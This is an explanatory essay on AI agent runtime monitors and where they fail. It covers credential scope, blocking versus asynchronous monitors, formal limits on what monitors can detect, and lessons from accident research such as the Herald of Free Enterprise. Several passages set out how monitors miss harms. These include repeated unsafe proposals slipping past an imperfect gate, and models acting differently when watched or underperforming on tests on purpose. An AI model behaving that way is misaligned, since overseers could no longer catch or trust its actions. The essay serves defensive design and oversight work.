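# AI agent risks that runtime monitors cannot catch, and the controls that address them

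## What runtime monitors watch and what they can miss

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. A runtime monitor is software, often a second AI model, that watches an agent while it runs and can log a step, raise an alert or block the step. Monitors catch bad steps, but much of what makes an agent dangerous is in place before it takes any step. Because monitors mostly watch events, they can miss existing conditions such as a credential that gives access to too many records, a backup that nobody has tried to restore, or an alert that goes to someone with no authority to stop anything.

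### Tools, credentials and permissions

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models. The model reads the task, makes a plan and picks the next step, but it can't act by itself. To look up an order, for example, it writes a request that names a tool and gives the details. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before picking its next step. Some tools only fetch information, while others change things by writing files, sending emails or running commands.

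Most useful tools require a login, so the software attaches a credential to the call, such as a password or an access token (a string of characters that works like a key). A database that receives the call checks the credential, but not why the agent wants the record. The agent can therefore do whatever its credentials allow, which may be far more than anyone asked it to do. An agent told to read only one customer's record can still read every customer's record if its credential gives access to them all. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documentation separates access from approval for Codex, the company's coding agent. One setting controls where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and another controls when it must ask a person first.

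Least privilege is the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the limit at "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". Automatically expiring tokens enforce the time limit. But Kim and colleagues note that complicated settings lead even technical users to grant excessive privileges.

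Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer customer emails. During the pilot, an engineer gave the agent a credential that opens every customer's record, because that was the quickest way to get lookups working, and set no expiry date. The shop keeps a list of credentials that must be renewed every ninety days, when someone checks whether each one is still needed and how much access it requires, but nobody added the agent's credential to that list.

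### Where a monitor sits, and whether it can stop anything

A monitor works from a trace, the ordered record of the agent's inputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Few monitors get all of it. Some check only the inputs, looking for malicious instructions in a customer's email or a web page the agent has fetched. Others read the visible reasoning, the text a model writes while reaching a decision. A monitor can also check tool calls at dispatch, after the model requests them and before they run, or read the database and operating system logs afterward. More detail helps with detection, but as Kim and colleagues point out, it also takes more storage and computation and exposes more private data.

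A monitor's position matters less than whether it can hold a tool call. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, separates monitors that only observe an operation from those that hold it until they reach a verdict. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how the second kind works. The monitor suspends the tool call, works out what state the system would be in afterwards and checks that state against a policy. If the policy allows the state, the tool runs and the monitor records the new state. If not, the monitor discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else.

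A blocking monitor also needs a rule for what happens to a call when the monitor crashes or responds too slowly. Under a fail-open rule, the call goes ahead without a verdict, while a fail-closed rule stops it. A shop that wants to avoid unanswered emails will be tempted to choose fail-open, but then the monitor won't block any calls while it is down.

OpenAI runs monitors of both kinds. Its *Misalignment monitoring* documentation describes a system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, while the agent keeps working, and can stop a conversation once it finds a problem. Auto-review acts earlier. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and write without approval, and a separate agent must approve any action outside it before the action runs. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this reviewer gets a compact transcript and the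 exact request, but none of the main agent's hidden reasoning.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and never reached the automatic reviewer, which checked the other 720 and refused 7. This division is sensible because the sandbox itself limits the 9,280. The reviewer also seems good at its narrow job, having refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. But the protection depends on where the sandbox boundary is, and users move it. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had written a rule that lets any command beginning with the word "python" run outside the sandbox. A Python command can do almost anything the user's account can do, and under that rule the reviewer checks none of these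 commands.

Monitoring is more common than access control, at least in the small sample available. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found some monitoring in all six but access control in only one.

### An ordinary day and the day of the accident

A customer emails the furniture shop to ask where her sofa is. The trace contains her email, the agent's reasoning that it should look up the order, a database call with her customer number, the record that came back, and a reply with a delivery date. The monitor correctly passes all of it.

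The trace would be identical if the agent had a narrow credential that opened only the record of the customer whose email it was answering. For months, the trace therefore shows no sign of the wide credential or the missing line on the renewal list.

Then a man writes in from his own email address, saying he needs to check the delivery address on "our other account", and gives a woman's name. The agent looks her up and sends him her address. She is his former partner, and she had moved so that he wouldn't know where she lived. The trace contains an email, a line of reasoning about being helpful, a lookup and a reply, almost the same as Tuesday's trace. With the narrow credential, the database would have refused the lookup, however convincing the model found the email.

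In accident research terms, the reply with the address in it is the active failure, the act that directly sets off the accident. The wide credential and the missed renewal are latent conditions, weaknesses that design, management or policy created earlier and that do harm only when something else goes wrong. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) points out that the form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, whereas people can find and fix a latent condition before anything has happened. The paper is about hospitals, where people commit the active failures, but the point also holds when a model commits them. Anyone who had looked up the support agent's credential during those quiet months would have seen how much access it gave.

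*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage at which its enabling condition arose, for agents that operate ordinary software. It assigns a problem mainly to the earliest stage at which someone introduced it or could still have constrained it. By that rule, the shop's accident belongs to the pilot, when the engineer attached the credential, even though nobody could see anything wrong until the man's email arrived. The paper offers this as a working aid, not a causal model, which seems right because the accident also happened partly because the AI model was easy to fool that day.

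### Four classes of failure

Failures that get past a monitor fall into four classes, according to whether and when it could have caught them.

1. The cause leaves nothing in the trace that sets it apart from safe operation.
2. The trace shows the act, but judging the act takes context or values that the monitor lacks.
3. The trace shows the act too late to prevent the harm.
4. The monitor was absent, or it raised an alert and nobody acted on it.

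The shop's credential is a class 1 cause on every day before the accident. Comparable cases occur in real systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over about eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. In each, something was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. The largest group, eight incidents, came from skipped deployment or registration steps and from diagnostic tools that were blocked but reported "normal". People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output and noticing something off. Wu selected the incidents for having a silent phase, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. They also come from a single system, and its own operator classified them. Still, they show that a forgotten registration step can go unnoticed in a system with 4,286 unit tests.

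Forgotten credentials can also leave an agent with too little access. If the engineer had set an expiry date and then forgotten to renew, the agent would eventually have lost access to its records. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) lists lapsed permissions and tokens among the ways long-lived agents break, and warns that the hardest failures need not produce an explicit error. It proposes a readiness check that the permissions and tokens an agent requires are still active. A shop could extend this check to find any that grant more access than they should.

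On the day of the accident, the problem moves to class 2. The monitor can see the lookup and the reply, but to flag them it would need to have been told that the two people no longer live together and that she wants her address kept from him. The trace would be the same if a happily married man had written the email. Neither the man's word nor the agent's would settle the matter, and Ferrando remarks that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. Even with better facts, someone at the shop would have to make a value judgement, because refusing all such requests annoys many couples in order to protect a few people from serious harm. If nobody has made that judgement, the monitor has no rule to apply. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists such policy gaps among the reasons monitors miss things, along with activity outside their view.

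For class 3, suppose the monitor does have the facts, but reads each conversation after it ends. It flags the reply within a minute, but the man already has the address. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its own asynchronous system, where an action may have finished before the monitor identifies a concern, and stopping the request does not undo the action. The shop can still use the late alert to warn the woman and shut off the credential before the next email comes in.

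Class 4 covers two breakdowns. One is a coverage gap, where agents run without a monitor switched on. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring covers requests through its Responses interface but not those through its Chat Completions interface. If the shop's email agent used the first and an older chat window on its website used the second, that monitor would cover the email agent but not the chat window, even though both used the same model and credential. Checks can also run without testing anything. Wu found 67 checks that had been running for months on empty strings.

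The other breakdown is a response failure, in which an alert does not lead to the action it calls for. In one of Wu's incidents, a component fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days, and nobody read the log line reporting it. OpenAI's automatic alert contains only an identification number, which the customer's own software must use to fetch the details, and even an alert marked as paused doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. At the shop, the alert might reach a night-shift worker who understands it but isn't authorized to revoke a credential. When CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on agents with five partner agencies in May, it named "accountability gaps" among the new risks.

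A single accident can involve several classes. The shop's accident had a class 1 cause and a class 2 act, and it would also have had a class 3 problem if the monitor had had more information but read the email late. The classes therefore apply to each cause and each act separately. For example, a faster monitor would help with a late alert but not with the credential.

### The objection that it depends on the view

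Whether it's true that no monitor can catch this failure depends on what the monitor can access. If it can read the credential's settings and the renewal list, the class 1 cause becomes visible. A short script that compared the credentials in use with the list would have found the one missing from the list on its first run.

A monitor can also catch more if it keeps track of earlier calls. If the danger had been bulk copying, with the agent reading out thousands of records one at a time, a monitor that judges each call alone could not have told the four-hundredth lookup from the first. *RATION* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, keeps running totals and evaluates each proposed call together with earlier ones. It blocks any call that would break an explicit limit. A call that crosses a softer behavioural threshold has to wait while the agent reconsiders, and the threshold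 then rises to 1.5 times its old value, so a threshold of 100 records would become 150 and then 225. This system could well catch bulk copying, but it would not have caught the shop's accident, because that took only one lookup.

The objection is correct, so anyone who claims that a monitor can't catch something has to specify the monitor's view, meaning what it can observe. Ferrando states the condition exactly. Roughly, if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with that view can get both right. For the four classes, the monitor's view is the trace.

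The distinction still matters when a monitor can see more. Even if we call it a monitor, the script that reads the renewal list inspects permissions, and it would give the same result with the agent switched off. Whoever runs it can narrow the credential immediately instead of watching what the agent does with it. Widening a monitor's view also adds risk. A monitor with enough information about every customer's private life to stop the man's request would need broad access to sensitive records, which is the same weakness it was meant to guard against. And some facts aren't recorded anywhere. If the woman never told the shop why she moved, a monitor could have checked every file the shop had and still approved the reply.

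## What theory says a monitor can and cannot detect

Ferrando's condition about identical histories has a short proof, which also shows how large the monitor's errors have to be.

### Two firms and one delete command

An accountancy firm and a law firm each use an agent to clean up their storage. Both firms let the agent delete anything they could restore. Both agents send the same command, which deletes a volume of client files. The accountancy firm restored its backup in a drill last month and could do it again by evening. Nobody at the law firm has tried to open the recent backups, and the backup job has been writing empty files since April.

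Both firms run the same monitor on the same instruction, reasoning and command, so it raises an alarm with the same probability, p, at each. The accountants don't need an alarm, so the monitor's false-alarm rate there is p. The lawyers do need one, so its miss rate there is 1 − p. These two rates add up to 1 whatever p is, so a more capable model can reduce errors at one firm only by increasing them at the other.

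Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a version of this limit that also covers situations that look similar but not identical. They measure the difference with the total variation distance, δ, which is the largest gap between the two situations in the probability of any one observable event. It is 0 when the monitor's observations follow the same pattern in both situations and 1 when they never overlap. The chance of letting the unsafe action through plus the chance of refusing the safe one is at least 1 − δ. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the same limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe cases a monitor passes and the share of unsafe cases it catches. Balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + ½δ.

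Suppose a "backup skipped" warning appears in 30% of traces at firms with broken backups and in 10% at firms with working ones, and the traces are otherwise alike. Then δ is 0.2. The best possible monitor raises an alarm whenever the warning appears, with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 70%. Its balanced accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The language models that Xu tested as monitors often scored well below the maximum possible in their tests.

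A longer memory doesn't help a monitor if the complete histories of a clean run and a compromised run match. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that, for agents that run through many rounds, a monitor that stores and reprocesses the same transcript is still equally likely to raise an alarm on either run. Adding monitors with the same view doesn't help either. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations without reading their targets. If the agent switches from deleting things on a scratch branch to deleting them on the main branch at the same rate, adding more of these counters won't detect the change, but a single monitor that reads the targets would.

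The limit disappears once the monitor's view includes something that differs between the two firms. A script that reads each firm's backup settings, and preferably restores a file from last night's copy, would give different results at the two. If the test is reliable, δ rises to 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out. But the script checks the backup rather than the agent's behaviour. It would give the same result with the agent switched off, and the lawyers could have run it in April. A firm could sensibly have a gate run the script whenever the agent asks to delete something, but the useful evidence would still come from the backup.

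Wan and colleagues point out that a system can also be safe without anyone resolving the ambiguity while it runs. A design-time rule can exclude the dangerous case, for example by keeping agents away from any database that has not passed a restore test. Or the gate can admit only actions that are acceptable in both cases, such as moving the volume to a holding area for thirty days. If no such action exists, the system switches to a fallback already shown to be safe. Passing the request to a person is a common fallback, but it helps only if the person checks the backup, because someone who reads only the trace has the same limit as the monitor.

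### Which policies a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees every step a program takes and can halt the program before the next one. By definition, these monitors use only the steps they observe, so the class excludes any tool that analyses the program's code or uses information about what the program might have done in other runs.

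Schneider's answer is that they can enforce only safety properties. The term is technical and means, roughly, that some specified bad thing never happens. Three conditions have to hold:

- Whether a run breaks the policy depends on that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that follows can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A similar rule could bar an agent from sending email after it has opened the payroll folder. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the folder and, if it has, halt the agent the next time it tries to send email. Access control is also a safety property, so a monitor could have restricted the furniture shop's agent to one customer's record if someone had given the monitor that rule.

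A promise that something will eventually happen is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. If the policy is that a customer who pays gets served, the service might still come after the record ends. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but it can't make the seller deliver. Agents often take on such duties. An agent that takes a database offline to repair it has to bring it back online, and halting the agent halfway guarantees that it won't.

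Monitors can't even enforce all safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect that someone has waited too long, but it can't prevent this because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds this distinction to the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can hold an agent's email, but it can't stop a customer from replying to one that was sent.

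Detection is less demanding than enforcement, since the monitor only has to reach a verdict. Under the standard definition, from Pnueli and Zaks (2006), a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would permanently settle whether the property holds. Until the property is settled, the monitor has to report "don't know", so Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives monitors three verdicts instead of two.

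The rule that someone eventually responds to every alert an agent triggers isn't monitorable. An alert that has gone unanswered for forty days might get an answer on day forty-one, and even if people have answered every alert so far, they might ignore the next one forever. Adding a one-hour deadline makes the rule monitorable, because a single alert still open after an hour breaks it. Software still can't enforce the rule, because it can't make a person answer. A monitor may also never reach a verdict, since monitorability guarantees only that one remains possible.

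Schneider's monitors can only halt a program. Later researchers studied edit automata, which can also hold actions back and release them later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a payments assistant to show what this adds. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, which is a policy that isn't a safety property. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until the assistant issues the confirmation and then releasing both. If the confirmation never comes, the payment isn't sent.

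Most agent guardrails can't hold calls back, because they have to decide on each call before the agent goes on. If a guardrail allows the payment, it can't undo the payment later, and if it blocks the payment, it spoils any run in which the confirmation would have followed. Ray proves that such a guardrail can enforce only safety properties whose state it can track. Letting it substitute a different action doesn't enlarge that set, though it can make refusals less disruptive. Holding calls back also has a practical problem. If the payment is held until the confirmation is written, an assistant that needs the payment receipt to write the confirmation will wait forever.

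These results also assume that the monitor can correctly determine whether a step is bad. That is easy for a cap on transfers, which only requires adding up numbers. For a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal. Ray shows that the information available to the monitor sets a best possible trade-off between false blocks and misses. Only better information can improve it. This limit is the formal counterpart of the class 2 failures, in which the monitor observes the act but lacks the context to judge it.

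### Policies that compare runs

Schneider's condition that each run can be judged alone also excludes many policies about leaks. Clarkson and Schneider later called such policies hyperproperties. A hyperproperty classifies sets of runs as acceptable or unacceptable, where an ordinary property classifies individual runs, so checking a hyperproperty can require comparing one run with another.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. Its user lets it share when she is free but not why she is busy. In two versions of her week, she has the same free slots and is busy on Tuesday morning. The assistant offers Tuesday afternoon if the busy block is an ordinary meeting, but Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Both messages offer a time when she is free, and neither mentions an interview. But the choice of slot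 depends on why she is busy, which she never agreed to share.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this kind. Any single run could have come from an assistant that always offers Thursday. That assistant leaks nothing, so an alarm would be false. None of the six guardrail systems they surveyed compares runs. Xu puts two worries about AI models in the same group: that a model behaves differently when it believes someone is watching, and that it deliberately underperforms on a test. Each is a difference between what the model does in two situations.

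The theorem applies only to monitors that never raise false alarms, and a monitor that tolerates some can catch more leaks. It could block every message the assistant sends after reading the calendar's details, although that would stop most of the useful messages too. Real leaks can also be obvious from a single run, such as when an assistant mixes up two customers' data and gives "O+", a blood group, as a delivery address. The theorem therefore shows that some leaks are invisible in a single run, but it does not show that most are.

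To catch subtle leaks, a tester can run the assistant twice, changing only the secret, and compare the results. Since a language model's answers vary by chance, one pair of runs usually isn't enough. Xu shows that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in behaviour, so a leak that shifts the assistant's choices by one percentage point takes about a hundred times as many runs to detect as one that shifts them by ten. It would be simpler to give the assistant a calendar feed that marks each slot only as free or busy, because it can't leak reasons it hasn't read.

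### Alarms that come too late

Some hidden faults eventually become detectable, but with no limit on how long that takes. Bollig describes a system in which every faulty run behaves this way, eventually producing a signal that reveals the fault. Similarly, the fault in the lawyers' backup will show up the first time someone tries to restore a file, which may well be an hour after the deletion.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, state the condition a monitor must meet when harm builds up gradually. The expected detection delay plus the reaction time must be shorter than the escape time, which is how long the system takes to drift from normal operation to its safety limit.

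In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, a trading agent that is taking on too much leverage starts 2 units below its limit and drifts toward it at 0.1 units per second, so the escape time is 20 seconds. The monitor takes a noisy reading every 0.1 seconds and needs about 35 readings to detect the drift at a false-alarm level of one in a thousand. Detection therefore takes about 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05, which leaves plenty of time. If the monitor takes a reading only every 30 seconds, however, 35 readings take more than 17 minutes, and the agent passes its limit before the second one. By the same formula, the monitor would need a reading at least every 0.57 seconds to react in time. Allowing fewer false alarms also slows detection, since a level of one in a million roughly doubles the number of readings needed. The numbers are illustrative, so only the inequality carries over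 to other agents.

An irreversible act such as a wire transfer may have no escape time. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if such acts occur at a rate Λ, the probability of at least one during a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), regardless of the number of monitors. At a rate of one in a thousand per day, the probability is about 31% over a year. The proof depends on the assumption that the act is instantaneous and nothing the monitors do affects its rate. That is reasonable for monitors that only react to what they observe, but it excludes a gate that holds each call until a check is finished. Nagaraj and Lee count confirmation steps and compulsory delays as changes to the system's design, because they create a gap between the request and the point of no return. A fast enough monitor can intervene during that gap. In one case an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, which is ample time for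 an automatic check but not for a person who first has to read an alert.

Recovery also takes time. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, studied attacks on industrial control systems in which the alarm is correct, the operators respond as planned, and the recovery still fails. In their water treatment testbed, the tank normally stands at level 80, the alarm goes off at 90 and the tank overflows at 100. The attacker gradually lets in more water and drains less, then switches to full inflow just before the water reaches the alarm level. By the time recovery starts, the water has reached 96. The operator correctly closes the inlet valve, but the valve takes about 3 seconds to shut and the water rises about 1.5 units per second, so the tank overflows.

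In a miniature factory, the attacker gradually speeds up a robot until it is following another robot too closely into a shared kiln. After the alarm, the robot can't slow down soon enough, and an emergency stop might make it drop its load. In a simulated chemical plant, recovery involves venting gas from the overheated reactor, which puts more load on the equipment that neutralises the gas and raises the risk that toxic gas escapes. Agents can cause similar problems in software. If an operator revokes an agent's credential halfway through a database migration, half the records may be left in a format that nothing can read.

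Recovery came too late in 392 of the 517 scenarios that Abbas and colleagues tested, but their software generated the scenarios to find such cases, so this isn't an estimate of how often late recovery happens. A more informative result is that the number fell to 111 with earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment settings could change, and additional recovery steps. Engineers have to choose all of these before an attack begins.

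### Rare harms among a million actions

Even a fast monitor with a good view can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. In 2000, Axelsson made this point about detecting computer intrusions, and the same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

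| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred alerts is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, and a reviewer who has just closed two hundred false alerts may not read the next one carefully. An accurate monitor can therefore contribute to a response failure (class 4).

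Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, since even perfect detection would add only one true alert. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Rechecking every alert with a second monitor that had the same error rates would leave 98 true alerts and about 100 false ones, if the two monitors made mistakes independently. But monitors that read the same log tend to make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee show that when monitors share a source of error, the benefit of adding more levels off.

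Giving the monitor fewer actions to check also helps. Suppose a sandbox contained 92.8% of these actions, the share in OpenAI's snapshot, and was tight enough that all 100 harmful actions required leaving it. The monitor would then check 72,000 actions and raise about 720 false alerts alongside its 99 true ones. About one alert in eight would be real, without any improvement to the monitor.

Misses can also add up, because agents usually try again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals. If an agent submits up to ten different unsafe proposals and carries out the first one that passes, it succeeds 40% of the time. With up to fifty proposals, it succeeds 92% of the time. This can happen without any bad intent. These figures assume that the gate's errors are independent, and retrying would not help against a gate that made the same judgement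 every time. Wan and colleagues propose working out the whole set of permitted actions before the agent picks one, and making sure that none of them is unsafe.

### How often each class occurs

These proofs don't establish how often real failures fall into each of the four classes. The argument about the two firms holds whether one firm in a thousand has a broken backup or one in two does, and the 100 harmful actions in a million are an assumption. A company can't find the true figures in its monitor's logs alone, because a class 1 cause leaves nothing distinctive there and a missed class 2 act looks like any other approved call. It has to get them from other sources, such as accident investigations, scans of credentials and backups, and surveys of what people do when an alert arrives.

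## What accident research says about latent conditions

Accident investigators were looking for causes like these decades before AI agents existed. An investigator works backward from the accident and can read maintenance files, staff rosters and budget meeting minutes, none of which would appear in a record of what the operator did. Investigators can therefore examine much more than a monitor can, but only after the harm has occurred.

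### From incubation periods to Swiss cheese

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, gave an early general account of latent conditions in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He read official inquiry reports and found that disasters tend to have an incubation period, often lasting years, in which problems build up that nobody notices or that don't fit what people believe about the hazard. One of his main cases was the 1966 disaster in the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school. The slide took minutes, but the National Coal Board had been piling waste on top of a spring for years, despite complaints about the tip. *Learning from safety science* (Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues, 2023) places Turner's work at the point when researchers began to treat disasters as organisational events and not just engineering problems.

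The psychologist James Reason came to accident research through everyday slips, such as spooning cat food into the teapot in the early 1970s while a hungry cat howled at the door. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how this interest grew into a theory of industrial accidents during the 1980s, as reports on disasters such as Chernobyl kept revealing causes far from the operator.

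In 1988 Reason compared these causes to pathogens that live in a body for years and make it ill only in combination with something else. On this view, a system with more pathogens is more likely to have an accident, and a more complex system has room for more of them. People higher up an organisation can also create more of them, because their decisions affect more of the work. Reason first called these weaknesses latent errors. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, suggested "latent conditions" because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. For example, a manager may reasonably approve a broad credential for a two-week pilot, but the credential is dangerous if it still works after the pilot ends.

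Reason and Wreathall drew the first version of the Swiss cheese model in 1987. Wreathall sketched overlapping planes to represent the layers of defence in a nuclear plant, and Reason added holes to them. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later proposed showing the planes as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm or a procedure, and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice.

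Reason set out the theory in *Human Error* (1990) and revised it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). After reading more accident reports, Reason made a revision in 1993 that matters a lot for agents. It added a path by which management decisions damage the defences directly, so an accident can happen without any operator error. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) gives the two space shuttle disasters as examples, since nothing the crews did contributed to either. The law firm's cleanup agent was in a similar position, because the empty backups made even a routine deletion harmful.

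### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 a British car ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The UK government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the number of deaths as 193. Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation had confirmed 188 when it reported that September.

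Sheen's report identified the active failures. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who was supposed to make sure someone closed them, had left the car deck believing the assistant bosun was on his way.

The open bow doors were visible from the quay but not from the bridge, which had no light to show their position. Under the company's standing orders, the captain was to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem. Nobody did, so from the bridge this departure looked like all the safe ones. A monitor that read every message to the bridge would have had the same difficulty as the monitor at the law firm with the empty backups, because the absence of a report usually meant that the doors were closed.

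Most of the latent conditions existed long before the ship sailed. The company assigned one fewer deck officer to the Zeebrugge route than to the Calais route. Its orders in effect required the loading officer to be on the car deck and on the bridge at the same time. Managers were pressing crews to leave early. The Zeebrugge berth didn't suit the ship, so the crew had to fill ballast tanks to lower the bow for loading, and the ship sailed before they had pumped the tanks out. In 1983 a sister ship had left port with its doors open because the man responsible for closing them was asleep. Captains had since asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had refused.

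*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) traces the causes of the Zeebrugge ferry accident through six areas of work, from ship and harbour design to scheduling and operating the vessel. Some of these causes had nothing to do with the open bow doors, such as the added equipment, overweight trucks and excess passengers that made the ship less stable. People in each area were trying to save money or time, and they could not easily see how decisions in the other areas had reduced the ship's margin of safety.

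An indicator light is a very simple monitor, and it would probably have prevented the Herald accident, so the case is poor evidence that monitoring is useless. But an observer could not have learned why the light was missing by watching the bridge that evening. The explanation was in the company's correspondence, which anyone with access could have read before the ship sailed. The light also would not have fixed the overloading or the loading officer's impossible orders.

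### How the conditions build up

Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who worked on the safety of industrial plants, attributes accidents like this one to gradual drift. People have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries. If they are too inefficient, the firm fails. If the work is too hard, they can't keep it up. If they go past the limit of acceptable performance, an accident may happen. Management presses them to be more efficient and they want to save effort, so they tend to move toward the third boundary. Safety campaigns counter this drift only while someone keeps them going.

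Extra layers of defence can hide the drift. If a system has several defences, breaking one usually has no visible effect, so the person who broke it comes to believe that the shortcut is safe. Whether it is safe depends on which other defences people elsewhere have weakened. Rasmussen concludes that defences in such systems tend to decay when the pressure to cut costs dominates. Preventing the act that triggered an accident may then achieve little, because another ordinary variation in someone's behaviour would probably trigger it later.

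The OpenAI users who let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox may well have been drifting in this way. Each approval request takes a little time, a broad rule removes the requests, and on most days nothing bad happens. Rasmussen preferred making the boundary visible to the people working near it to widening the safety margin, because people may just use up the extra margin. For these users, that could mean showing which files and networks a rule exposes as they write it.

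Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. As the flights returned safely, the engineers came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

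The people Vaughan studied mostly followed NASA's procedures, but their standard for what was acceptable had shifted, one documented decision at a time. Making a boundary visible doesn't help much if people have good-faith reasons to redraw it after every success. *RATION*'s rising thresholds could loosen in the same way, since a long run of harmless crossings would leave a much looser limit. *RATION*'s explicit limits don't move, which is a good reason to use them for the most serious harms.

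Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some accidents follow from two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily follow. Coupling is tight when one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to stop or improvise. A system with both properties will occasionally produce an accident from several small failures whose combination nobody anticipated. Adding a safety device can make things worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

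If Perrow is right, inspecting for latent conditions has a limit, because a reviewer can check every part of a system and still miss a dangerous combination. Other researchers replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents. Perrow also had no precise scale for complexity or coupling, which makes the theory hard to test. It doesn't fit the Herald very well either, because leaving port with the bow doors open is obviously dangerous and had happened before. The theory seems to apply better to an agent with access to email, payroll and a company's live servers, where a message in one system can set off a change in another within seconds. Holding deletions for thirty days would loosen that coupling even if nobody could list all the ways the systems interact.

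### The dispute over the Swiss cheese model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, considers Reason's model a new version of a much older one. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, compared the events leading to an injury to a row of five falling dominoes. The first stood for a worker's "ancestry" and social environment, later ones for personal faults and unsafe acts, and the last for the injury. Leveson says that Reason only replaced the dominoes with slices of cheese, and that his model still assumes a chain of failures with a single root cause, concentrates on human error and overlooks causes that originated years earlier.

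Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, replies that none of this is true of Reason's theory. The claim about old causes is the easiest to check, since latent conditions can lie dormant for years. The argument about dominoes depends on what "cause" means. The first domino's fall is sufficient to bring down the rest if nothing interferes, but a hole in one slice of cheese doesn't make a hole in the next, and the next defence normally stops the hazard. Each hole is only a necessary cause, meaning the accident would not have happened without it.

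Leveson has a better point about independence. Reason's picture makes it natural to think of the slices as independent, and Hopkins concedes that real defences often aren't, though he doesn't blame the model for this. Suppose a bad delete command does harm only if the monitor, the human approver and the backup all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one bad command in a thousand does harm. If they always happen together, because one budget cut ended the monitor's updates, the approver's training and the restore tests, one in ten does. Counting defences without checking for shared causes of failure could therefore understate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

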